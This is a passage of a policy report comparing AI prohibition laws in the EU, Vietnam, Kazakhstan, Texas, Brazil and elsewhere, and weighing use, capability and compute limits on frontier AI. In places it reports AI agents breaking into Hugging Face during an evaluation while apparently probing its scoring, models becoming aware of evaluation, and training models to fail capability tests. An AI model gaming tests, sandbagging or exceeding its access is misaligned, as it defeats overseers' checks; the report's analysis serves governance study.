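| Developing capabilities | The article itself protects the development of "any capabilities referred to" in the ban | A recital protects the development of capabilities to generate images, videos and audio in general |

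Parliament's draft exempted systems with effective safeguards, and a provider relying on the exemption would probably have had to prove that its safeguards were effective. In the final text, inadequate safeguards are part of what makes a system illegal, so the authority presumably has to prove that they were inadequate. Anyone drafting limits on frontier development would probably do better to copy Parliament's structure, because a developer knows far more about its own model than a regulator, and an authority might spend months establishing that a safeguard was too weak.

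The protection for developers also weakened. Parliament's draft would have protected work on the capability the ban targets, depicting real people naked without their consent. The final recital mentions only the general ability to generate images and other media, which almost every maker of such systems needs anyway.

The industry paper did not oppose the ban itself. It preferred Parliament's draft to the Council presidency's, which it called "overly broad and ambiguous". It supported the exemption for systems with effective safety measures and the assurance that the ban would not restrict the development of underlying capabilities. Its larger request was to delay the whole Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. The legislators postponed the high-risk duties but not the rules for general-purpose models.

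AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, supported the ban. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) set out its position during the negotiations. They argued that EU law already dealt with the spread of sexual deepfakes on online platforms, while national laws differed widely, and that a ban in the AI Act would also hold the companies behind the tools used to make them responsible.

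But Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also wanted the ban to cover only systems without adequate safeguards. Users share ways to get around a system's restrictions (jailbreaks), and no provider can guarantee that it will block them all. They therefore opposed banning systems whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. If another company removes a model's safeguards and builds an undressing app with it, they wanted that company to be liable instead of the model's original provider. They worried that a broader ban would damage open-source AI, where anyone can download a model and alter it.

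AlgorithmWatch was stricter than the industry paper in other respects. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann called for safeguards "as stringent as possible", both in the underlying model and in how it handles users' requests, and wanted providers to review and test them regularly. They also wanted any app that edits pictures of real people to obtain those people's consent, except for art and satire. Recital 12 of the final law expects only systems intended for intimate material to have a way of collecting and demonstrating consent.

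A human rights group and an industry lobby both accepted the ban, and both wanted it to spare providers with good safeguards. This agreement probably helped the ban pass so quickly. A limit on frontier development would be more divisive, particularly if it stopped training no matter what precautions a developer took.

### The argument over "reasonable and adequate"

Many of the hard cases under the new ban will depend on whether a provider's safeguards were "reasonable and adequate". Recital 12 lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and giving people a way to report abuse. The measures have to be reasonable for the specific system. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. Providers also have to account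 for foreseeable attempts to get around the measures without significant technical modification.

Paragraph 1a refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while under the recital it can be enough to reduce its likelihood sufficiently. Neither gives a number. Suppose the photo editor receives a million attempts a day to undress someone, and one in 10,000 succeeds. The company could say that its safeguards work 99.99% of the time, while a victim's lawyer could point out that the editor still produces a hundred illegal images a day.

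The reference to the state of the art is also a problem because it makes the standard depend on what the industry has developed. That may be acceptable for nude images, since filters and refusal training already exist, but the standard would give weaker protection against dangers that nobody yet knows how to control.

Open-source models are also likely to cause disputes. A company that runs its editor on its own website can block requests or close accounts, but it loses that control over a model it releases for download. Recital 12 accounts for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. This meets some of AlgorithmWatch's concern, but it could also mean that a provider has to correct less after giving up control of its model. The regulation also does not define "significant technical modification". If anyone can remove a model's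 safeguards in an afternoon with a free tool, an authority might reasonably decide that the modification was not significant and that the provider should have foreseen it.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans are open for public comment until 8 January 2027, according to its press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers therefore have to comply now with a standard that the Commission has not finished explaining. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, so a court may have to decide how often a safeguard can fail and still count as reasonable.

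### The first days of the ban

Individuals and organisations can both complain to the authorities and enforce the ban directly in court. On the day it took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked what they were doing to keep nudification apps, which undress people in photographs, from spreading through their services. Many users find these apps through an app store or a search engine, so the Commission may achieve more by pressing a few large companies than by pursuing each small developer.

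A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but some countries may not be ready to enforce it. The Brussels Times reports that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper enforcement framework.

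The fines may also deter small operators less than the headline figure suggests. Jarovsky points out that the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover. An undressing app with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000.

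## Checking whether other countries' ban lists reach further

The EU wrote its newest ban to exclude development. If a law elsewhere already bans building a dangerous system, a drafter could copy its wording. At first glance, laws in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Texas seem to do this, because they forbid people to develop or create certain AI systems. A Brazilian bill would too.

A ban's verb, such as "use" or "develop", determines how early it applies, and its object determines what it applies to. "No one may develop software for stalking people" applies from development onward, but the maker of a general-purpose model can ignore it because the model isn't for stalking. To limit frontier development, a ban needs a verb that covers training and an object that describes the model's abilities or size instead of a harmful purpose.

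The table gives both parts for six countries and states as of December 2026. The Vietnamese wording is from VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the government's news portal. The Kazakh wording is from an unofficial translation of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Texas wording is from the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*.

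| Law | Status | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since 1 March 2026 | "Developing, providing, and deploying or using" | AI systems "for the following purposes", such as exploiting vulnerable groups |
| Kazakhstan, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since 18 January 2026 | "creation and operation" | Systems with any of seven "functional capabilities", such as manipulating people |
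| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | "may not develop or deploy" (in most of the bans) | Systems with a forbidden aim, such as "the intent to unlawfully discriminate" |
| Brazil, bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate, waiting in the Chamber of Deputies | "development, implementation and use" (translated) | Systems for listed purposes, and autonomous weapons |
| Peru, regulation under Law 31814 | In force since January 2026 | "uso" (use) | Uses classed as "indebido" (improper), such as manipulating people's decisions |
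| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | None | None |

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a risk-based law without a banned tier. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or hiring, and requires companies to label AI-generated content. It also requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks. Korean drafters who wanted to limit frontier development could build on that computing threshold, but they would have no existing list of bans to extend.

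Peru's list has the opposite limitation. It does ban things outright, but only uses, so it applies even later than Article 5.

### Vietnam: a law that covers training

Vietnam's law covers the widest range of activities. It applies to research and development as well as to supply and use, and it defines a "developer" as anyone who "designs, builds, trains, tests, or fine-tunes" all or part of a model. The EU Act has no comparable term for a company that only trains models.

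Article 7 then forbids developing, supplying or using AI for four purposes:

- committing acts that the law already prohibits
- deceiving or manipulating people intentionally and systematically with simulated persons or events, where this causes serious harm
- exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable groups in order to harm them or others
- creating or spreading falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety

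A company that trains a model able to give competent advice on biological weapons is not covered unless it trains the model for one of these purposes. An inspector worried by the model's ability would still have to prove what the company wanted the model for.

Two other bans in Article 7 don't depend on what the system is for. One forbids collecting or using data to train AI in breach of the laws on data, privacy, intellectual property or cybersecurity. It could make a training run illegal, but only because of where the data came from. A developer with a licence for every document could train as powerful a model as it liked. The other forbids obstructing or disabling the human oversight that the law requires. This ban addresses fears about losing control of AI more closely than anything in the EU's list, but the law binds organisations and individuals, so it would cover an engineer who switched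 off the monitoring but not a model that learned to evade it.

An earlier draft of Vietnam's AI law included a banned tier. According to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*, the science minister presented the draft to a National Assembly committee on 17 November 2025. It would have banned developing, supplying or using "unacceptable-risk AI systems" in any form, including those that may cause serious, irreparable harm to human rights, national security or public safety.

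The words "may cause" describe a system's potential, so a regulator could have argued that a model with dangerous abilities qualified, whatever its maker intended. But the draft's examples were more conventional, starting with systems designed to support illegal activities, and a developer would have cited them to argue for a narrow reading.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the law without the unacceptable-risk category on 10 December, just over three weeks after the minister's presentation. The final text has high, medium and low risk levels and lists prohibited acts in a separate article. Vietnam therefore bans several AI practices but has no prohibited-practice tier.

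### Kazakhstan: a ban on "functional capabilities"

Kazakhstan's wording looks the most like a capability ban. Article 17 prohibits creating and operating systems "possessing one of the following functional capabilities". Read literally, this could outlaw an ability regardless of how anyone uses it.

Interpreted that broadly, the ban would cover almost every frontier model. One of the seven capabilities is determining a person's emotions without their consent, and an ordinary chatbot can detect from a message that its writer is upset. Another is creating and distributing AI output that Kazakh law prohibits. If that includes malware, the ban might cover any model that writes good code.

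Kazakh authorities are unlikely to apply the law this way, since its stated goals include developing AI and encouraging its adoption. Most of the seven entries also describe something harmful or unlawful that a system does to people, such as exploiting a disability or processing personal data illegally. An authority would probably ask whether somebody had built or run the system for that purpose. No publicly known decision addresses this question.

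The form of the sentence is still worth copying. A drafter could keep "creation" and "functional capabilities" but replace Kazakhstan's list with a kind of capability it doesn't cover, such as the ability to break into protected networks without human help. The law would then ban the development of systems with that capability.

Kazakhstan's AI law nearly included a related ban. In early 2025, members of the Mazhilis, the lower house of parliament, began work on a draft that would have prohibited creating fully autonomous AI systems or releasing them into circulation, without requiring proof of a harmful purpose. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* reports that the draft defined these as systems that make decisions regardless of pre-set parameters and are outside their owner's control.

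Even so, the draft would have been a poor limit on frontier development. A very capable model is not fully autonomous as long as its maker can correct it or switch it off, so a company could have kept training more powerful models until it lost control of one, by which point a ban would be of little use.

The final law drops the prohibition but keeps a category of "high autonomy" for systems whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel. It leaves the rules for creating and operating these systems to other Kazakh laws, so parliament could add a ban to one of those laws without creating a new category.

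Mammadov (2026), in *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law*, reported the law's entry into force on 18 January, citing the responsible ministry.

### Texas: developing with a bad intent

The Texas law shows most clearly that including the word "develop" in a ban does little by itself. One section bars a person from developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or criminal activity.

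The company behind Locksmith, the imaginary hacking tool, might train a successor that can enter protected networks unaided. Training it would count as developing an AI system, but the ban wouldn't apply because the company wants to sell the model to banks and does not aim to encourage anybody to commit a crime. The ban still wouldn't apply if the model were ten times better at hacking, because the clause contains no test of ability. If a customer turned the model into a chatbot that recruits people for burglaries, the customer would break the law, and another section protects the company from liability for that customer's conduct.

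By contrast, the ban applies from the start to someone who builds a crude chatbot to goad teenagers into hurting themselves, even if the underlying model is years out of date. Because the ban depends on the developer's intent, it does not distinguish weak models from strong ones.

The bans on systems for infringing constitutional rights and for making illegal deepfakes require even more, because they apply only if that is the developer's "sole intent". A second, lawful aim may therefore be a defence. The law also specifies that a worse outcome for one group isn't enough to prove intent to discriminate. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes this higher intent standard as one of the features meant to make the law friendlier to innovation than similar laws elsewhere.

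The law's enforcement rules further weaken the word "develop." The attorney general may not seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. The attorney general can still seek an injunction, so the word has some legal effect, but the company first gets 60 days to correct the violation. The attorney general can also demand information under this law only after a consumer complaint, and a model still in the laboratory has no consumers. Once a system is deployed, a frontier developer could treat the penalties as a minor expense, since they are at most $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected and $40,000 a day for one that continues.

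### Brazil: developing a weapon

Brazil's bill is a harder case, because one of its bans describes what a system does, regardless of intent. Vilela, summarising the bill for the news outlet BSB Capital, lists systems that "select and attack targets without human intervention" (in translation) among those of "excessive risk", the bill's name for its banned tier. A manufacturer would break this ban by building such a weapon, even without firing it.

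The ban still covers only weapons, however. A general-purpose model might recognise vehicles in video, plan routes and write control software. One company could build it into crop-spraying drones and another into an armed drone that chooses its own targets. Only the second company would have developed a banned system. The model's developer would have supplied the most difficult component of both, and the ban does not limit how capable that component may become.

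The Senate's text also excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence, which presumably include most autonomous weapons. It leaves out research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, much as the EU Act does, so the word "development" in the ban may add less than it seems to.

"Development" was a late addition. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's original 2023 bill prohibited only implementing and using the listed systems. A Senate committee approved a replacement text on 5 December 2024 (Zanatta and Rielli, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, 2024), and the full Senate passed it five days later. The archived English translation in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023) appears to be of the original bill, so anyone working in English has to be careful about versions.

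None of this is law yet. The bill went to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, according to the records of the Senate (Senado Federal). In July 2026 the Chamber's vote was postponed until after the national elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still the deputy responsible for the bill in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), and no vote is publicly known to have taken place since. The ban list could still change, because the deputies can amend the text, which would then go back to the Senate.

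### What the lists copied and what they added

Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that Vietnam took many of the concepts in its law from the EU Act. The other countries' lists also overlap with Article 5, to different degrees.

| List | Close to Article 5 | Local additions |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Manipulation; exploiting vulnerable groups | Any unlawful purpose; falsified content that threatens security or public order; unlawful training data; disabling human oversight |
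| Kazakhstan | Manipulation; exploiting vulnerabilities; social scoring; biometric categorisation; emotion recognition | Unlawful processing of personal data; producing output that other laws prohibit |
| Texas | Social scoring and biometric identification, both for public bodies only; sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime; infringing constitutional rights; unlawful discrimination; sexual chatbots that imitate children |
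| Brazil | Manipulation; exploiting vulnerabilities; social scoring by public bodies; crime prediction; live biometric identification; child sexual abuse material | Autonomous weapons |
| Peru | Manipulation; crime prediction based on profiling | Autonomous lethal force in civilian settings; mass surveillance without a legal basis |

The bans in Texas and Kazakhstan resemble the EU's but differ in scope. Texas's ban on social scoring repeats the EU's tests almost word for word, including worse treatment in an unrelated context, but it still lets private companies score people. Kazakhstan bans the scoring itself, whether or not it leads to worse treatment, unless another law permits it. It also bans emotion recognition without the person's consent in every setting, while the EU's ban covers only work and education.

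Texas and the Brazilian Senate dealt with AI-generated child sexual abuse material before the EU did. The EU's ban now goes further than Texas's because it can apply to a provider who never intended such material to be generated.

None of the local additions mentions training compute, self-improving AI, or help with biological weapons. Legislatures that start from the same European template tend to reproduce its gaps, so the five lists are weaker evidence against a frontier ban than five separate decisions to leave frontier development alone would be. The abandoned drafts in Vietnam and Kazakhstan are more informative because they contained broader prohibitions that were later dropped, though neither country's final law explains why.

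### International texts

If one country alone stopped frontier training, the work might only move abroad, so an international commitment is valuable to a drafter. The commitment with the most legal force is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and non-members can also join the convention.

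Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can therefore comply by considering a ban and deciding against it, although the mention of a moratorium is encouraging for anyone drafting a pause. The provision again covers uses of AI rather than its development.

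The convention binds only the parties that ratify it. Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover an evaluation in which AI agents escape and attack a hospital's network, but it would be hard to extend to a training run from which nothing has escaped.

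The European Parliament approved the convention for the EU by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has used stronger language, warning that new developments could lead to a "super" AI that escapes human control, "with disastrous consequences", and calling for democratic oversight from development to deployment. PACE's texts do not bind governments, and the oversight it called for would fall short of a ban.

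UNESCO, the UN agency, adopted its non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It covers the whole life of an AI system, starting with research, but its clearest prohibition concerns use: AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". A drafter could cite it to show that governments widely accept that some AI practices should be off limits, but not that they accept limits on building AI.

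The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) does go beyond restricting how AI is used. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, signed it that September, asking governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The call doesn't settle what the limits should be, but its organisers published examples. Some are use bans, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command. Others would prohibit developing systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or systems that people couldn't shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

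This wording bans developing an ability, as a frontier limit must, but the examples are too short to serve as law. An agent that can rent a server and install software can probably copy itself, whether or not anyone has authorised it to, so the ban might cover many products already on sale. A statute would need a test that distinguishes having the skill from being able to use it against the operator's wishes. The call is not binding, and less than four weeks before its deadline, no such agreement is publicly known.

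The European Parliament took up a similar idea on 12 November 2026, in a resolution on AI and EU institutions. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports that MEPs want an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for technologies with global security and societal implications, and want the EU to take a leading role. The vote was 405 to 133 with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution is not binding and mostly concerns other matters, such as electoral law and EU institutions' use of AI.

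The resolution's comparison with nuclear weapons goes further than the rest of its text. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture or acquire them, so the treaty restricts making the weapons as well as using them. An AI treaty modeled on it could include a ban on development. But the nuclear treaty let the five countries that already had the weapons, including the United States and China, keep them. A close copy might stop newcomers from building frontier models while leaving the current leaders free to continue. The resolution also calls for safeguards that do not unnecessarily hamper innovation, which suggests that many of its supporters were not voting for a halt.

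MEPs had disagreed about the details three weeks earlier. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes a debate in which the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky called for an "AI restraint treaty" with binding rules that would include the United States and China. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, responded to calls for more regulation by saying that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the global rules. Voss's inspectors would step in earlier than most regulators do now, but his tests, like the EU's bans, would be tied to when a product goes on sale.

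## Choosing what to forbid: a use, a capability, an amount of compute or a line of research

No foreign ban list contains a clause that a drafter could copy to limit frontier development. The drafter has to choose what to forbid, and the main options are a use of AI, a capability, an amount of training compute, or a line of research. Lawmakers have nearly always chosen uses. Their reasons matter because opponents of a frontier limit will probably repeat them.

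### Why the EU's drafters banned uses

An early list of possible EU bans covered research as well as uses. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Two of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online shop Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines" that nobody in Europe should cross. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that they wanted to rule out, among other things, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and running AI systems in disguise. They also wanted to rule out research on autonomous weapons.

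Twenty-three of the experts came from companies such as Google, IBM and Airbus, and industry members pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Metzinger (2019) noted in slides for the European Parliament in March that no non-negotiable red lines remained. The published guidelines instead listed "critical concerns", including the development of lethal autonomous weapons. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the concerns as matters to consider carefully.

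The group also dropped a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become intelligent enough to act independently. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but not something to ignore. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the warning stayed. The group reduced the warning to a footnote, which added that many members considered such risks unrealistic. Smuha, who coordinated the group, found the same split among the more than 500 people who commented on the draft. Lobbying therefore explains the loss of the red lines better than the loss of the section on long-term risks, because the experts disagreed about those risks.

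Metzinger concluded that only the next European Commission could realistically set red lines, according to extracts from his article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. That Commission proposed the AI Act two years later. Article 5 covered social scoring and facial identification by police, while the transparency duties covered disguised AI. The Act left out the red line on research, and it excludes AI systems built exclusively for military purposes.

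In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 draft, the Commission argued that the techniques behind AI's benefits can also create new risks. It therefore wanted only the minimum necessary rules, aimed at concrete situations that already justified concern or could reasonably be expected to in the near future. The draft came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when few officials would have expected models to help people make biological weapons in the near future.

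The Commission did not calculate which practices were bad enough to ban. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in its impact assessment or later guidelines. In the impact assessment, the Commission conceded that nobody could put a monetary value on the effect on fundamental rights. This slightly helps anyone drafting a limit on frontier development, because opponents can hardly demand a calculation that the Commission did not make for the existing bans.

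The best argument for use bans is that one capability can serve good and bad ends. Smuha calls AI a "double-edged sword". Locksmith, the imaginary hacking tool, finds the same security hole whether a bank or a burglar uses it. Banning the capability would deprive the bank of a defence and might not stop a burglar who could get a similar tool abroad.

### Harm without a harmful purpose

The argument assumes that somebody has a bad purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI's own purpose was legitimate, since it was testing its models. A clause against using AI to attack other people's computers would have given the company no reason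 to stop the test before the break-in.

Use bans also add little where the purpose is already criminal. Someone planning to release a pathogen already risks life in prison in most countries, so a fine under an AI law is unlikely to deter them. The ban has to bind the company that supplies the model, but that company's own purpose is to sell a chatbot, which is lawful.

A use ban doesn't have to depend on intent. Legislators could extend the foreseeable-output test in the EU's deepfake ban to instructions for making weapons. That would address much of the misuse but not accidents during training or testing, because the provider's duty begins only when it supplies the system or puts it into service.

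### Whether risk laws assume that the technology will be built

Kaminski (2023) objects more generally, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, that treating AI's harms as risks is a choice that brings in tools and problems from other fields. Regulators struggle with harms that people dispute or cannot quantify, and the public has few ways to take part. Lawmakers also tend to overlook stricter tools, such as conditional licensing. In a shorter account for Lawfare, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she adds that choosing risk regulation already involves a decision to develop and use AI, so the remaining argument is about safeguards.

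The political scientist Olaf Corry described a similar pattern in his 2012 paper on climate change, *Securitisation and 'Riskification'*. Politicians "securitise" a danger when they present it as an urgent threat to survival and use it to justify exceptional measures. They can instead "riskify" it by treating it as a set of conditions that make harm possible and managing those conditions over the long term. In AI policy, a moratorium belongs to the first approach, while audits and risk assessments belong to the second. Corry did not regard riskification as simply a weaker response, and it has an advantage here because emergency measures are hard to keep up for years.

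The history of the EU Act offers some support for Kaminski's view. The expert group's second report, in June 2019, recommended a ban on mass scoring, further work on red lines and a risk-based approach, according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The campaign group Access Now welcomed the ban but objected that the report's overriding aim was to get AI adopted as widely and quickly as possible (Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*).

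A risk-based law can still stop people from building something. EU rules on genetically modified micro-organisms sort laboratory work into four risk classes, and a laboratory needs official consent before it starts work in the two highest. These rules regulate risk long before there is a product. Kaminski's point is better understood as a claim about the burden of argument. In a law organised around safeguards, whoever proposes a ban has to explain why no safeguard would be enough. This makes a pause easier to defend than a permanent ban, because its supporters can name the missing safeguard and the pause can end when someone supplies it.

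The way a regulator ranks risks matters too. Gasiola and colleagues discuss expected risk, which multiplies each harm's probability by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Suppose one system has a 10% chance of harming 1,000 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million. The expected number of victims is 100 for the first and 10 for the second, so a regulator who relied on the formula would worry more about the first. The one-in-a-million figure would also be mostly guesswork. Gasiola and colleagues give AI-assisted bioweapons as an example of an event too rare to measure, and warn that someone who goes only by past observations would set its probability at zero. Their severity-first reading of the Act avoids the problem, but the drafter of a frontier limit should write that priority into the clause rather than leave it to interpretation.

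### Four objects compared

A ban on a use is the easiest to write but the least suitable for limiting frontier development. Bans on a capability, an amount of compute or a line of research can apply earlier or more broadly, but each has drawbacks.

| Object | What an inspector measures | When the answer is available | How a developer could evade it | Harmless work it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
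| Use | Sales material, contracts and customers' conduct | When somebody supplies or uses the system | Sell a general-purpose model and leave the purpose to customers | Very little |
| Capability | Results of tests on the model | Mostly after training, though interim versions give some warning | Train the model to fail the tests, or add tools afterwards | Network defence, vaccine research |
| Training compute | Number and type of chips, and how long they run | Before training, from the plan | Find a more efficient method, or divide the run | Large models with no dangerous abilities |
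| Line of research | Records of what each computing job was for | Before a large training run, if the records are honest | Describe the work as safety research or product development | Safety research that resembles capability research |

### A capability

A capability ban needs a threshold, which is a description of the forbidden ability written before anyone tests for it. Several AI developers already set such thresholds voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which a company specifies in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

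To test whether a model would help novices carry out a biological attack, a company can have them attempt a simulated version of the main steps, and compare how often they succeed with and without access to the model. If 5 in 100 succeed without the model and 20 in 100 with it, the model has quadrupled the success rate. A statute would have to define who counts as a novice, how large an increase is too large, and whether it matters more that the rate quadrupled or that four out of five novices still failed.

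The bigger difficulty with a capability threshold is that the last stages of training may add abilities that were missing from the interim versions a company could test. The threshold therefore works better as a condition for release than as a ban on development. The British and American bills on superintelligence have the same problem because they define their target largely by what it could do.

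The tests may also become less reliable as models improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated or trained, and the main methods of auditing their alignment to degrade further.

Outside evaluators also depend on what a company lets them see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A court deciding whether a company had crossed a legal threshold would need to see the evidence, and so would the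 company's opponents.

A drafter might use a general score instead of a separate test for each danger. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses a method from exam statistics that estimates test difficulty and model ability on a common scale, even if not every model has taken every test (*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal limit were 155, nobody could tell from that result whether the model was lawful.

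Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such scale has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. The step from 150 to 155 might matter far more or far less than the step from 145 to 150. A general score also doesn't show what a model is good at. A model that excels at mathematics and one that excels at breaking into networks could both score 155.

### An amount of compute

A major advantage of limiting compute is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training. An inspector can check the plan against the number of chips and how long they run, without predicting what the model will be able to do. The disadvantage is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

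*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that developers' algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today would require 10^26 ÷ 6^t after t years. The table also shows a slower rate because such estimates are uncertain.

| Time from now | Cost if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Cost if it improves threefold a year |
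|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the capability falls below 10^25 floating-point operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, after about 15 months. At the threefold rate, this takes about 25 months. At either rate, a fixed limit would stop preventing the capability within a few years, and perhaps before the legislature had finished its first review.

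The obvious remedy is to lower the limit regularly. If the European Commission did so by delegated act, Parliament and the Council would have three to six months to object. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by 36% to 59% in that time. A clause could instead lower the limit automatically, but a limit that started at 10^26 operations and fell sixfold a year would be 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. That is less than Meta used for the largest Llama 2 model in 2023, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The ban would then cover many companies and some universities whose models are far from the frontier.

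The arithmetic may overstate how quickly small developers catch up. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones. In its invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Gains that a leading company measures on its largest models may therefore be smaller for someone trying to reproduce an old capability with a hundredth of the compute.

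Recent evidence weakens the case for a limit of 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there pointed out that the very strongest models could still have used more. But a ban on larger runs, even if in force all year, would not have affected most of Anthropic's new models.

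Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly argued that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, although McCandlish expects the change to affect his company more than most. His proposal was for regulating large developers, and it doesn't show that 10^25 would be a sensible limit for a ban. An inefficient developer could exceed that limit while training a mediocre model, and a more efficient developer could train a dangerous model without reaching it.

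A limit on each training run also does not cover everything else a company does with its chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Much of that can go into individually small experiments, which make the next large run more efficient.

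### Limiting loss instead of compute

OpenAI has suggested a measure that takes efficiency into account. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means a better model. A loss of 0.9, using natural logarithms, is a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between that many equally likely options.

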